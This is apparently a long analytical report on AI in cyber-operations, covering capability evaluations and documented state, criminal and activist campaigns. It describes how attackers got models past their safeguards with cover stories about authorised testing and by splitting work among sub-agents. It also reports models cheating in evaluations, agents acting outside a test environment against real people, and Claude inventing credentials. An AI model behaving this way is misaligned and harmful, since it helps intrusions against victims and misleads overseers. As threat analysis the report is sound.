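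Open-weight models trail the leading closed models by several months. In July 2026 AISI found that the best one it had tested, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, roughly matched leading closed models from four months earlier on puzzles and one from almost seven months earlier on ranges. During most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, also tests models on subjects outside security. CAISI (2026) put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, eight months behind the leaders overall, while AISI put it five months behind on security puzzles.

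Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, shows how much the lag depends on the skill being tested. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one attempt out of ten, only three months after Mythos Preview first did so. It averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 averaged by Claude Opus 4.6, which is five months older. On ExploitBench, however, it reached full control on none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models at the time did so on about 20.

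If open-weight models continue to lag by four to seven months, one as capable as GPT-6 Astra would appear between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight developers can match the unusually large jumps of 2026. These developers may take longer to reach the 39 percent score on new flaws than to succeed on the ranges.

### How to read the scores

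A model that usually fails can still be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. All of k independent attempts fail with a chance of (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with a chance of

1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 0.1, ten attempts give a 65 percent chance of at least one success. An attacker needs 1/p attempts per success on average, so if each attempt costs c, the expected cost of a success is c/p. The table assumes $50 per attempt.

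| Success per attempt, p | At least one success in 10 attempts | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | $5,000 |
| 10% | 65% | $500 |
| 30% | 97% | $167 |
| 60% | more than 99% | $83 |

Testers report different quantities. AISI's puzzle scores are averages over attempts, so they estimate p, the chance of success on a single attempt. ExploitBench gives credit for the best of five attempts. Irregular publishes both kinds of figure for a set of ten long attack scenarios. GPT-6 Astra solved nine of the ten at least once, but succeeded in 59 percent of its attempts. OpenAI also tests whether models can work out what a program does without its source code, and GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2 percent of those challenges within four attempts. If the challenges were equally hard, a success rate of 70 percent per attempt would be enough to produce that score.

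Challenges vary in difficulty, which limits what repeated attempts can achieve. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance against half of its targets and no chance against the other half. Its average p is 10 percent, but ten attempts at each target will break into only about 45 percent of them, compared with 65 percent if every target had the same 10 percent chance. More attempts can never raise the total above half. The same limit applies to running a cheaper model many times. At the prices AISI used in July, a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could buy 71 runs of the cheaper model for the price of one. The extra runs are useful only if the cheaper model fails by chance rather than because it lacks a skill that one of the steps requires.

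Small samples add more uncertainty. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 percent. Kimi K3's single success in ten is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 45 percent, so its expected cost per success is uncertain by a factor of more than 100.

### From the test to a real target

The most serious difference between these tests and a real intrusion is the lack of defenders. AISI says that its older ranges had no one watching for intruders, no software to stop them, and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. It therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. Zero Energy has stronger protections, but still no security team. On a real network, defenders may respond to a failed attempt by closing the route. The next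 attempt would then be less likely to succeed, and the formula would overstate the benefit of trying again. Failure may also expose the attacker. With the previous section's illustrative penalty of $500 per attempt, a success at p = 0.1 costs $5,500 instead of $500.

Irregular's evasion scores suggest that this gap matters. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 15 percent of FrontierCyber challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 38 percent, but both scored about 50 percent on evasion. A model that can break into every undefended network could still fail against a company that notices it in the first hour. Most companies take longer to notice an intruder, however. The Chinese group described by Mandiant stayed in its victims' networks for almost a year on average.

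Some test scores are too high because the model already had the answer or could look it up. ExploitBench shows the effect of flaws in the training data, and CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a task from Cybench, a public set of 40 puzzles, by finding the answer online. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. Such shortcuts make a score less reliable as a measure of hacking skill, although an attacker would accept any route that works. During one comparison of two ranges, agents also took actions outside AISI's test environment, against real people and organisations.

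A test's budget can lead it to overstate or understate what real attackers could do. OpenAI's browser test used up to 64 sub-agents for more than a day, which may cost more than an ordinary criminal would spend on an uncertain project. But a limit of 100 million tokens is modest for an intelligence service. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit, and AISI expects it would have gone further with more tokens. AISI deliberately set a low limit of 2.5 million tokens in its time-horizon tests, because without it the best models solve too many tasks for AISI to calculate a horizon.

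There is less evidence from real systems, and most of it comes from owners testing their own. AISI staff spent two weeks using several frontier models to search a staging copy of the institute's cloud platform for configuration errors. They found several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The platform was a working, defended design rather than a puzzle, so the result shows that models can find weaknesses that competent owners overlook. Because the staff directed the search and already had access, the exercise is weak evidence of whether an outsider could have got in unnoticed.

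Testers also switch off the safeguards that normally make a model refuse to help with an attack. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) emphasises that AISI did this for Zero Energy. The NCSC nevertheless responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now. A customer of the public version would meet refusals and monitoring that the testers did not. The difference can be large even when the underlying model is the same. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos share one model, but Fable, which is open to everyone, has strong cyber safeguards, while Mythos goes only to approved organisations. Results without safeguards therefore overstate what an ordinary customer can do, but they are a fair guide to what someone could do with stolen weights. The distinction hardly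 exists for open-weight models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks that AISI and CAISI set, and when DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a puzzle, AISI asked again.

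## How states use AI in cyber-operations

Documented campaigns help answer two questions that test results leave open: whether attackers can get past a model's safeguards, and whether their agents succeed against defended networks. Anthropic has published the fullest accounts of state campaigns, because the attackers used its Claude models. These campaigns include a Chinese operation in 2025 and a Russian one in 2026.

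### A Chinese campaign against 30 organisations

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation by a group that it calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored. GTG stands for "generative threat group", the company's label for attackers who misuse AI. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Its investigators spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as they found them and notifying organisations.

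The operators had built an offensive framework around Claude Code. Claude broke each attack into small technical jobs and passed them to sub-agents, while the framework kept track of the results. The operators got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and to be running a defensive test. Dividing the work helped the deception, because a sub-agent that only has to check whether a password works can't tell that the password is stolen. The deception worked long enough for the operators to launch the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems.

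| Phase | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations and supplied the cover story |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped networks and catalogued hundreds of services, for several targets at once | Set the general direction |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Found a flaw, wrote and tested an exploit, and got in (1 to 4 hours in one example) | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack (2 to 10 minutes) |
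| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and worked out which systems each one opened | Reviewed the passwords and approved access to especially sensitive systems |
| Collecting data | Searched a database, copied it and sorted the contents by intelligence value (2 to 6 hours in one example) | Approved what to take (5 to 20 minutes) |
| Keeping records | Logged every step so that another operator could take over | Apparently passed lasting access to other teams |

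In the two examples that give times, people account for about 3 to 5 percent of the total time, assuming longer agent runs had longer reviews. Anthropic estimates a higher human share of the whole effort, at 10 to 20 percent. The additional human work was presumably choosing targets, starting the campaigns and checking results. Anthropic does not say whether its estimate includes building the framework.

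GTG-1002 wrote little malware of its own, unlike the Chinese group in Mandiant's 2013 report. It relied on free network scanners, password crackers and other programs that security testers routinely use, and put its programming effort into connecting them to Claude. This saves money on tools as well as labour, but the operators had to check Claude's work because it frequently overstated its findings. It invented credentials and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries.

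### How far to trust the account

Outsiders cannot verify much of this. In its public report, Anthropic did not name the victims or explain why it attributes the group to the Chinese state. It also left out the server addresses and file fingerprints that would let other defenders look for the same intruders.

The estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work is based on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, which peaked at several operations per second. An ordinary script can also work faster than a person can type, so speed alone can't show how much of the judgement came from the model. Anthropic's better evidence is that Claude took in far more data than it wrote, as one would expect of an agent sifting through stolen files.

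Some experts accepted the account but doubted how widely the method would work. The experts interviewed by Breaking Defense (2025) agreed that agents could not yet hack the hardest targets, such as nuclear command systems, which often have no internet connection. One of them, Jason Healey, could imagine agents working well against smaller defence suppliers "but not the majors". Axios' *AI models are perfecting their hacking skills* (2025), published a month after Anthropic's report, judged that fully autonomous attacks were not yet possible.

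That judgement held for less than a year. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that Google's researchers call exploit_agent. The system compares widely used software before and after each patch, works out which flaw the patch fixes, drafts an exploit and uses it, with no person involved at any stage. Healey's distinction between small and large companies also looks weaker now that OpenAI's models have broken into AISI's well-protected Zero Energy range, although the range had no security team.

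Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes another group, suspected to be Chinese, that used two agent frameworks similar to GTG-1002's against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One framework kept a running record of the target's exposed systems so the agent could choose its next tool. The report makes Anthropic's account of GTG-1002's method more believable, but it doesn't confirm who that group's victims were or how much of the work its agents did. The doubt about isolated systems remains, since neither company describes a break-in to one in these cases.

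### A Russian campaign centred on Ukraine

In September 2026, Anthropic published a more detailed account of a group it calls GTG-20006, which had used AI at every stage of its espionage. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The targets included ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies, think tanks and defence companies.

Much of the campaign was phishing, or tricking people into giving up access to their accounts. Agents researched and registered web addresses, set up the servers, sent the emails and watched for victims who fell for them. The group got into the email of at least eight organisations this way, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It also took over WhatsApp accounts by linking them to browsers it controlled, then copied conversations in bulk with read receipts switched off so that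 the owners wouldn't notice. At least two former senior Ukrainian officials were among the targets.

The group reached other people by breaking into at least three companies that run hotel guest Wi-Fi. It changed the Wi-Fi settings so that guests' devices connected to its own servers, where fake prompts offered malware. It could identify Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers by combining hotel guest records with data from the devices.

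Drone technology was a recurring target. GTG-20006 copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. It spent several days reverse-engineering the system and learned its design, its parts list, which suppliers it depended on and details of an unannounced product. Before AI agents, this analysis required engineers who could understand the stolen material. An intelligence service that can analyse a product in days may be able to use the information while it is still current.

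GTG-20006 is also the group, mentioned earlier, whose agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. The agents identified the part that had triggered detection, changed it, and repeated this until the malware went undetected. They then placed the new version on disposable servers, ready for use.

Anthropic argues that, "at least in theory", this shifts the burden back to defenders, who may need longer to write a new detection than the attacker needs to evade it. It does not report how long a rebuild took or how many intrusions the system saved. The method also works best against products that recognise malware by its appearance. A rewritten program still has to copy the mailbox and send it somewhere, so a defender who watches for unusual behaviour may still catch it.

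The evidence that Russia was behind the campaign is circumstantial but fairly strong. One operator, who used the handle "JackPoterz", speaks Russian. Anthropic considers the group's methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage, and its attribution matches public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) adds that the US government has linked Midnight Blizzard to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft had described the hotel Wi-Fi method in July 2026, so a second company had seen part of the operation.

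The group's choice of targets is probably the best evidence. A criminal might sell the national identity records, more than 300,000 of them, that the group took from a North African government authority, but it is harder to think of anyone outside the war who would want both the private conversations of former Ukrainian officials and the parts list of a military drone.

### Other groups linked to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran

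Anthropic's September report also covers GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators who probably live in Changsha. They targeted roughly 50 organisations and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Their AI agents examined the software of network and security devices around the clock, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Another 13 agents ran on a schedule and collected material from public sources, including US military websites, and a linked program summarised it in the style of intelligence reports.

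Two of the operators were undergraduates, and one was interviewing for a job in offensive cyber-operations at a Chinese security company. Their AI agents scanned foreign governments, but the operators concentrated their hands-on break-ins on victims inside China, which is unusual for a foreign intelligence service. They may have been contractors, or students building a portfolio that they hoped the state would buy. Anthropic notes that what they collected matched the state's priorities but does not claim that the state directed them.

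Google's evidence comes from its Gemini models and from its subsidiary Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for victims. Much of the activity it reports is far more ordinary than what GTG-20006 built, and uses AI as a programming aid. One Chinese group, APT27, used Gemini to speed up work on a program that probably manages a network of hijacked or rented devices, which can hide where the group's traffic comes from. Another told Gemini that it was a security expert and asked for help finding flaws in routers. Google also examined two malware families that Russian-linked groups used against Ukrainian organisations. A model had padded both with harmless code as camouflage, including 32 checks in one of them for whether the computer was on daylight saving time.

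Banning accounts has limited effect when attackers have used AI only for preparation. The Record's *Nation-state hackers ramping up use of Gemini for target reconnaissance, malware coding* describes how a Chinese group used Gemini to compile information on specific people in Pakistan. Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved, but the group still included similar targets in Pakistan in its campaign.

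North Korea uses cyber-operations to earn money as well as to spy, and its groups use AI for both. Google saw the North Korean group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check whether published exploits worked. Google's researchers consider the resulting collection of exploits impractical to manage without AI. Another group, UNC2970, poses as corporate recruiters and used Gemini to profile valuable targets in the defence sector, according to TechNadu's *State-Backed Hackers Use Gemini AI for Cyberattacks Aimed at Cyber Espionage*. *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Chinese and North Korean hackers were also using AI to analyse stolen information and spread through networks.

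North Korea also places its own people in remote technology jobs abroad under false identities, and their salaries help fund the government. In August 2025, Anthropic described workers who used Claude to invent career histories, pass coding interviews and then do the job. Some couldn't write basic code or communicate professionally in English without it. This is the clearest case of AI lowering the skill a state needs, because North Korea previously had to train such workers for years. The workers are also hard to catch by looking for intruders, because their employers give them access. Google Cloud forecast that North Korea would try to expand the scheme in 2026.

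The published examples from Iran are more modest. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* describes the Iranian group APT42 using models to search for official email addresses, reconnaissance that a person could do with a search engine and more time. This is weak evidence that Iran lags behind, because any more advanced agents a group ran on its own machines would not appear in Gemini's records.

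### The United States and its allies

Public sources mostly show which US agencies have which AI models and contain little about how the agencies use them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic espionage, was among about 40 organisations with access to Claude Mythos Preview. It was unclear how the NSA was using the model, but other organisations with access were mainly scanning their own systems for flaws. British intelligence had access through AISI.

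Semafor relays a report that the NSA is using Mythos offensively. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times (FT), reports that Anthropic had placed a handful of engineers inside the agency to help adapt the model to specialised uses. The FT's sources expected the model to be useful for entering the networks of countries such as China or Iran, but they didn't know whether the engineers were assisting active operations. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to a later model, Mythos 5, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026).

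US Cyber Command, which conducts military cyber-operations, is trying to avoid dependence on any one company. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, told Axios (*How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*, 2026) that the command was building systems that could switch between models, in case operators wanted even "an open-source made-in-China model". Though he did not mention it, an open-weight model running on the command's own computers would send no requests to an outside company, and a Chinese model would leave fewer signs pointing to the United States.

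American policy openly includes using AI for attack. The national cyber strategy of March 2026, quoted in Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, commits the government to adopting agents that "securely scale network defense and disruption". It is less clear how far commanders have put this into practice. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, told DefenseScoop that his staff discuss every day which risks an agent may take, and that so far people are responsible for all of them. An official quoted by CyberScoop credited cyber-operations with lowering the risk to American forces in Venezuela and described similar effects in Iran, but these remarks were about cyber-operations in general and do not show that AI agents took part.

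Gaps in the public record make it unwise to compare countries' use of AI in cyber-operations by counting published cases. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are American companies. When they catch Chinese or Russian operators, they ban the accounts and publish a report, but the NSA is an approved customer, and its work is classified. The public therefore gets detailed accounts of Chinese and Russian operations but learns about American ones mainly through leaks and interviews about purchasing.

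### What people still do

In both GTG-1002 and GTG-20006, people chose the targets. The operators of GTG-1002 also approved each move to a riskier stage, while those of GTG-20006 spent most of their time refining the agents' written instructions. Across its 2026 cases, Anthropic found that people kept control of choosing targets and reviewing results, even where agents worked unsupervised for hours or days.

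States have little reason to give up these decisions. A ten-minute approval adds little time to an attack that takes an agent four hours, while a mistake can do serious damage. An agent that enters the wrong network may expose access that a service took years to gain, or cause a diplomatic crisis. The AI-assisted testers in Yu and colleagues' experiment took stray actions, which shows that the danger is real. A criminal who attacks thousands of websites has more reason to let an agent decide, because the approvals add up and hitting a wrong target does the criminal little harm.

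Human control doesn't make an operation less harmful. Anthropic notes that people directed every step in several of the most serious compromises it investigated. Autonomy mainly determines how many victims a group can handle at once.

### Why skill no longer identifies the attacker

Investigators used to treat skill as a clue to an attacker's identity. Custom malware, zero-days and a campaign against dozens of organisations suggested that the attacker had a staff and a budget, and was therefore probably a state. Mandiant, for example, used its estimate of the size of a Chinese hacking group as part of its case that the Chinese military ran the group.

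Anthropic has concluded that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation. A group that includes two undergraduates can now search for zero-days around the clock, and a lone activist can run a campaign against dozens of organisations. Meanwhile, states have moved towards free tools that leave no distinctive traces. In November 2026, Google found CAIRN and PentAGI, two frameworks that anyone can download, in activity against an American aerospace organisation and several organisations in Asia.

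Exploit_agent shows why it is difficult to attribute an attack to a state. In 2024, a system that turned patches into working attacks without human help would have been strong evidence of an intelligence service's involvement. The code contained Russian comments, and victim data indicated that the operators had targeted French media, entertainment and education websites, but Google did not name a group or a state. Language is weak evidence because many criminals speak Russian, and an attacker who wants to mislead investigators can use a model to translate comments into any language.

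Targets and motives still help with attribution, as in the Russian case, but they identify an attacker only when few others would want the same information. A ministry's emails could interest a dozen governments. If attribution becomes harder, sanctions and retaliation become less likely, which lowers the expected penalty (r in the earlier cost formula) for states as well as criminals.

AI can also help investigators, because an operator who uses a model through an API leaves a record of their instructions, working hours, target lists and sometimes a nickname on the provider's computers. Anthropic, for example, could see the tasks that GTG-10007's operators gave their agents.

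However, each provider can see only how its own models are used, as Anthropic acknowledged in the case of GTG-1002. Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cyber defence agency CISA, suspected that attackers were abusing other companies' models in similar ways, according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025). An attacker can also split one operation between several providers, so that none of them sees the whole. Exploit_agent combined leading models with others that its operators ran themselves, and using self-run models leaves no record with any provider. The best-documented campaigns therefore come from attackers who were willing to work on an American company's computers, which a careful intelligence service has good reason to avoid.

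## How criminals, activists and individuals use AI in attacks

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an extortionist, labelled GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to break into organisations. The report was published in August 2025, the month before Anthropic detected the Chinese espionage campaign. The extortionist apparently hit at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Claude copied the victims' files, and the extortionist threatened to publish them unless the victims paid between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, typically within 48 to 72 hours. The extortionist did not encrypt any files.

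The extortionist still directed the work, giving Claude a file of standing instructions that contained a cover story about authorised security testing, a list of preferred methods and rules for choosing targets. In the simulated sessions that Anthropic published to illustrate the case, the extortionist also supplies login details, drops some targets and asks for particular databases. Within those limits, Claude decided how to get through each network and what to copy, and it read the victims' financial records to work out what they could pay. It also drafted "profit plans" that compared extorting an organisation with selling its data or blackmailing its donors.

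Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described Claude as "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. Even so, an attacker who has to set up each operation can run only a few at once.

By November 2026, criminals were also delegating more of the business side of their attacks to AI. Israel National News' *Using AI agent* (2026) reports that Russian hackers stole hundreds of thousands of files from an Israeli company, tried to extort $500,000, and used AI to set the demand and negotiate. The gang in Sygnia's story was too busy negotiating to collect a ransom.

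### Data thieves who finish in hours

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes several criminals the company suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing large amounts of data and threatening to leak it. These criminals mostly broke into systems with stolen passwords and access tokens. A token is a digital pass that keeps a program or user logged in, so whoever holds it can often get in without a password.

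One affiliate broke into an online software provider and used its systems to take data from about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then took about 34 hours to copy more than 2,100 sets of access tokens belonging to more than 40 corporate customers. AI agents did nearly all of this work. Another intruder carried out the three-hour cloud takeover mentioned earlier, which began with one stolen token. Google has also seen an AI framework build and run an attack in under six hours and collect thousands of logins, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* (2026).

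The affiliates found many of their tokens in places that nobody had bothered to search. A French-speaking operator known as "frkoo" used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and look for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code by mistake. The search relied on an ordinary scanning tool. AI mattered more afterwards, when the intruders had to understand an unfamiliar company's systems. Anthropic notes that the operators often did not understand the networks they were in and left the details to the model.

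The time and staff an attack required are better evidence of what AI added than the number of victims. In this case, a few people finished within hours. The number of victims is a poor measure because a single way into software or a service that many companies use multiplies the victims with or without AI agents, as in Cl0p's attack through MOVEit.

The affiliates found several ways to make money from this access. They stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to pressure the company to pay a ransom. One affiliate claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted.

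### Two students and a lone activist

The two undergraduates in GTG-10007, the Changsha group described in the previous section, worked on finding previously unknown software flaws, or zero-days, which are the scarcest resource in hacking. The group's AI agents took apart the software of network devices, guessed where a flaw might be, wrote an exploit and tested it on a copy in the operators' laboratory. They revised the exploit until it worked, then added it to a private collection. One workflow found a dozen or more possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic does not report how many of these were real, but the group did confirm several zero-days in a different product, which companies buy to detect intruders.

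Even a few real zero-days would be a large gain. But the students were already studying at a school of computer and communication engineering, and one had been an intern at a Chinese security company. Their case is good evidence that AI can multiply the output of people with some training, but it provides little evidence about its effect on people without any.

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029 worked alone to attack European political parties, media, think tanks and the companies that supply their software. The activist ran Claude for a month on API keys stolen from other customers and broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations on the target list. That success rate of at least one in three is far above the 6.4 percent assumed earlier for a ransomware gang, though breaking into a system is easier than collecting a ransom.

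The activist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the software behind many websites, and used Claude to write and debug the exploit in one session. The exploit worked on at least four sites. The activist's agents took about 140,000 records from a platform that manages political campaigns, some of which revealed people's political opinions. In another case, the activist tampered with the victim's backups so that restoring them would give the activist access again.

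The activist also built a search engine that combined the stolen data with tens of millions of records from older breaches, including national health identifiers. The activist published it on the dark web so that anyone could search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement. The main obstacle to such projects used to be the engineering, which would have needed several committed volunteers with the right skills.

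### Frameworks that anyone can download

GTG-1002 built its own offensive framework in 2025, and a year later attackers could download one. Developers publish these frameworks for penetration testers, but the software cannot check whether a system's owner has agreed to the test.

ARTEX, an autonomous penetration testing framework, is the best documented of these tools. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and a main agent divides it among planning and working agents, which record what they learn in a shared map of the target. When one route fails, the agents try another. ARTEX contains no AI model, so the user connects it to one. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) warns that the framework lets people with minimal technical expertise attack several targets at once. On the attackers' installations that investigators examined, the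 most common models were from DeepSeek's Flash family, which are cheap and rarely refuse a request presented as a penetration test.

CyberStrikeAI divides the work in a similar way. Its model runs on the attacker's server and sends commands to a small program on the victim's machine, which contains no AI and only carries them out. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes an intrusion at educational institutions carried out partly by hand and partly by AI agents. Chinese-speaking attackers, whom the security company Kaspersky could not link to a known group, broke in by hand and spent about a day looking around. After a two-week pause they installed the agent, which secured its access within two minutes and mapped the network in about five hours. A few days later it moved between machines, collected passwords and exported a database in less than an hour.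 *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes another operation that used the same framework with 44 agents.

PentAGI, which Google found in the aerospace intrusion, is a third framework of this type. Resecurity's *When AI Becomes the Attacker* lists it among several testing agents that make flaws easier to find and exploit. Anthropic found the activist and a Russian-speaking criminal group, GTG-50020, using publicly available frameworks like PentAGI. After finding a route that worked against one AI company, the group repeated it with small changes against about thirty such companies in four days. The group was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model but failed.

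The history of ARTEX shows how little control a developer has after publishing such a tool. A developer known as Autumn-27 released it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. Attackers were using it by August, and on 8 October the developer withdrew it, denying any connection with the attacks. By then other people had copies, which they renamed, translated and kept developing. Researchers at the security company ReversingLabs sorted 184 samples into 11 families of copies, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). Attackers used one copy, AntiFox, to search for the passwords and keys of Amazon cloud customers, according to TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft*. A month after the withdrawal, researchers could see more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the public internet. Some of these may belong to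 legitimate testers, and the count would miss panels on private networks.

ARTEX has state users too, including a Chinese espionage group whose planning agents processed about 1.4 billion tokens in one intrusion. At the earlier assumed price of 50 cents per million tokens, that would cost $700, which an individual criminal could also afford. In December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) described ARTEX as an example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks.

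### A hacker before and after he got an agent

A South Korean case allows a rare comparison of the same attacker with and without AI agents. In October 2026 police in Seoul announced the arrest of seven people accused of stealing 8.2 million personal records from more than 90 hospitals, private academies, businesses and other organisations. The alleged ringleader, aged 32, had been hacking since September 2025, at first with a program that scans websites for flaws. At the end of August 2026 he began using ARTEX and an AI coding agent. *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* (何, 2026), citing the police account, reports that he broke into 60 companies over the next 44 days.

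That leaves roughly 30 victims for the first year, or two to three a month, compared with about 41 a month once he had the agents. This roughly sixteenfold increase is well above the two to three times that Yu and colleagues measured among professional testers, and above the five to ten times in the simple calculation for a ransomware gang. Several things may inflate the figure. Police may have found recent break-ins more easily than old ones, he may have moved to weaker targets, and a break-in counts the same whether he took ten files or a million. The testers also had to work on one network for eight hours, while he could give up on a difficult company and try the next.

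Police said that an attack on this scale used to need a whole hacking group. The man was a former professional using a new tool. He had spent about three years running simulated attacks at a security company, though reports stressed that he had studied arts and sports and learned hacking from videos and blogs.

The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) reports that the group demanded 360 million won ($272,000) from 38 organisations, an average of about $7,200 each. That is less than half the $15,600 at which a target became worth attacking with AI in the earlier illustration. The attacker's costs may have been lower than the illustration assumed, or his success rate higher. He may also have ignored the risk of arrest, which made up half the cost in that example.

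### What 832 banned accounts show

These cases are not typical. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader picture, covering 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarised what each account did and matched the actions to MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, which gave 13,873 observations.

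| What people used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing attack tools or other capabilities | 69% |
| Writing malware (included in the row above) | 67% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 56% |
| Weakening a target's defences | 55% |
| Moving between machines in a network | 6.5% |

Most of these people used AI to prepare an attack, and few used it to navigate a live network. This pattern is closer to what Hughes and colleagues found on criminal forums than to the ShinyHunters cases. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move between machines had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

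Guru and colleagues calculated the risk score by adding points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage. The score measures how concerning an account's use of AI was and does not predict whether an attack would succeed. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. If the accounts were split about evenly between the two periods, chance is not a plausible explanation for a rise that large. The researchers acknowledge that better detection might explain part of it. Better models might also explain part of it, because the score counts the model's contribution, and an attacker with the same skills and aims would get more help from a newer model.

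The number of techniques an attacker used predicted risk poorly. The median account used 16, which might have suggested a well-resourced group five years earlier. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Across the sample, the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the risk score, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Technical skill had a similar correlation, 0.28, with the rest of the score. Each factor therefore accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in risk.

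Guru and colleagues conclude that dangerous attackers no longer differ from the rest in skill, but in the software they build around the model. The way the accounts entered the sample weakens this conclusion. If Anthropic notices accounts because the owner is plainly an expert or because the activity is plainly harmful, the unskilled people in the sample will mostly be those who did something alarming, while some experts will have done only fairly minor things. Skill and harm would then look almost unrelated among the banned accounts, even if they went together among attackers in general.

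A sample of banned accounts also cannot show what share of attackers use AI, because nobody knows how many attackers there are. The researchers chose these 832 accounts from a larger number of banned ones because they had enough detail to classify, which probably favours busy and careless users. The sample leaves out anything done with open-weight models or other providers. That could be one reason so few accounts show work inside live networks, since an attacker might ask Claude for help with code and do the incriminating part on a model that nobody monitors. The study also has no comparison group without AI, so it cannot show how many of these attacks would have happened anyway.

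### What still separates them from states

Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, summarised the September findings as showing that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. The cases largely support this for intrusions into ordinary companies. But states have other advantages, not all of which a better model supplies.

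Attackers differ in how patient they are. The ShinyHunters affiliates typically went straight for customer data and finished within hours or days, whereas the Chinese group that Mandiant studied stayed for months. AI agents could also stay for months, but criminals have little reason to wait, because stolen data earns nothing until someone sells it or demands a ransom. The activist who tampered with backups shows that individuals can plan for a long stay when they care about a particular victim.

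States also know more about their targets. AI has narrowed this gap where a model can learn what the attacker needs from the stolen files, such as how much a company can afford to pay. It helps less in working out which supplier's drawings a ministry needs, or with material gathered over many years. When the Chinese espionage group mentioned above used ARTEX against a Greek government body, its operator gave the agent a copy of a mail server's directory from 2022, with keys that still worked. A newcomer with the same software would not have had that file, though criminals can buy some old stolen data from each other.

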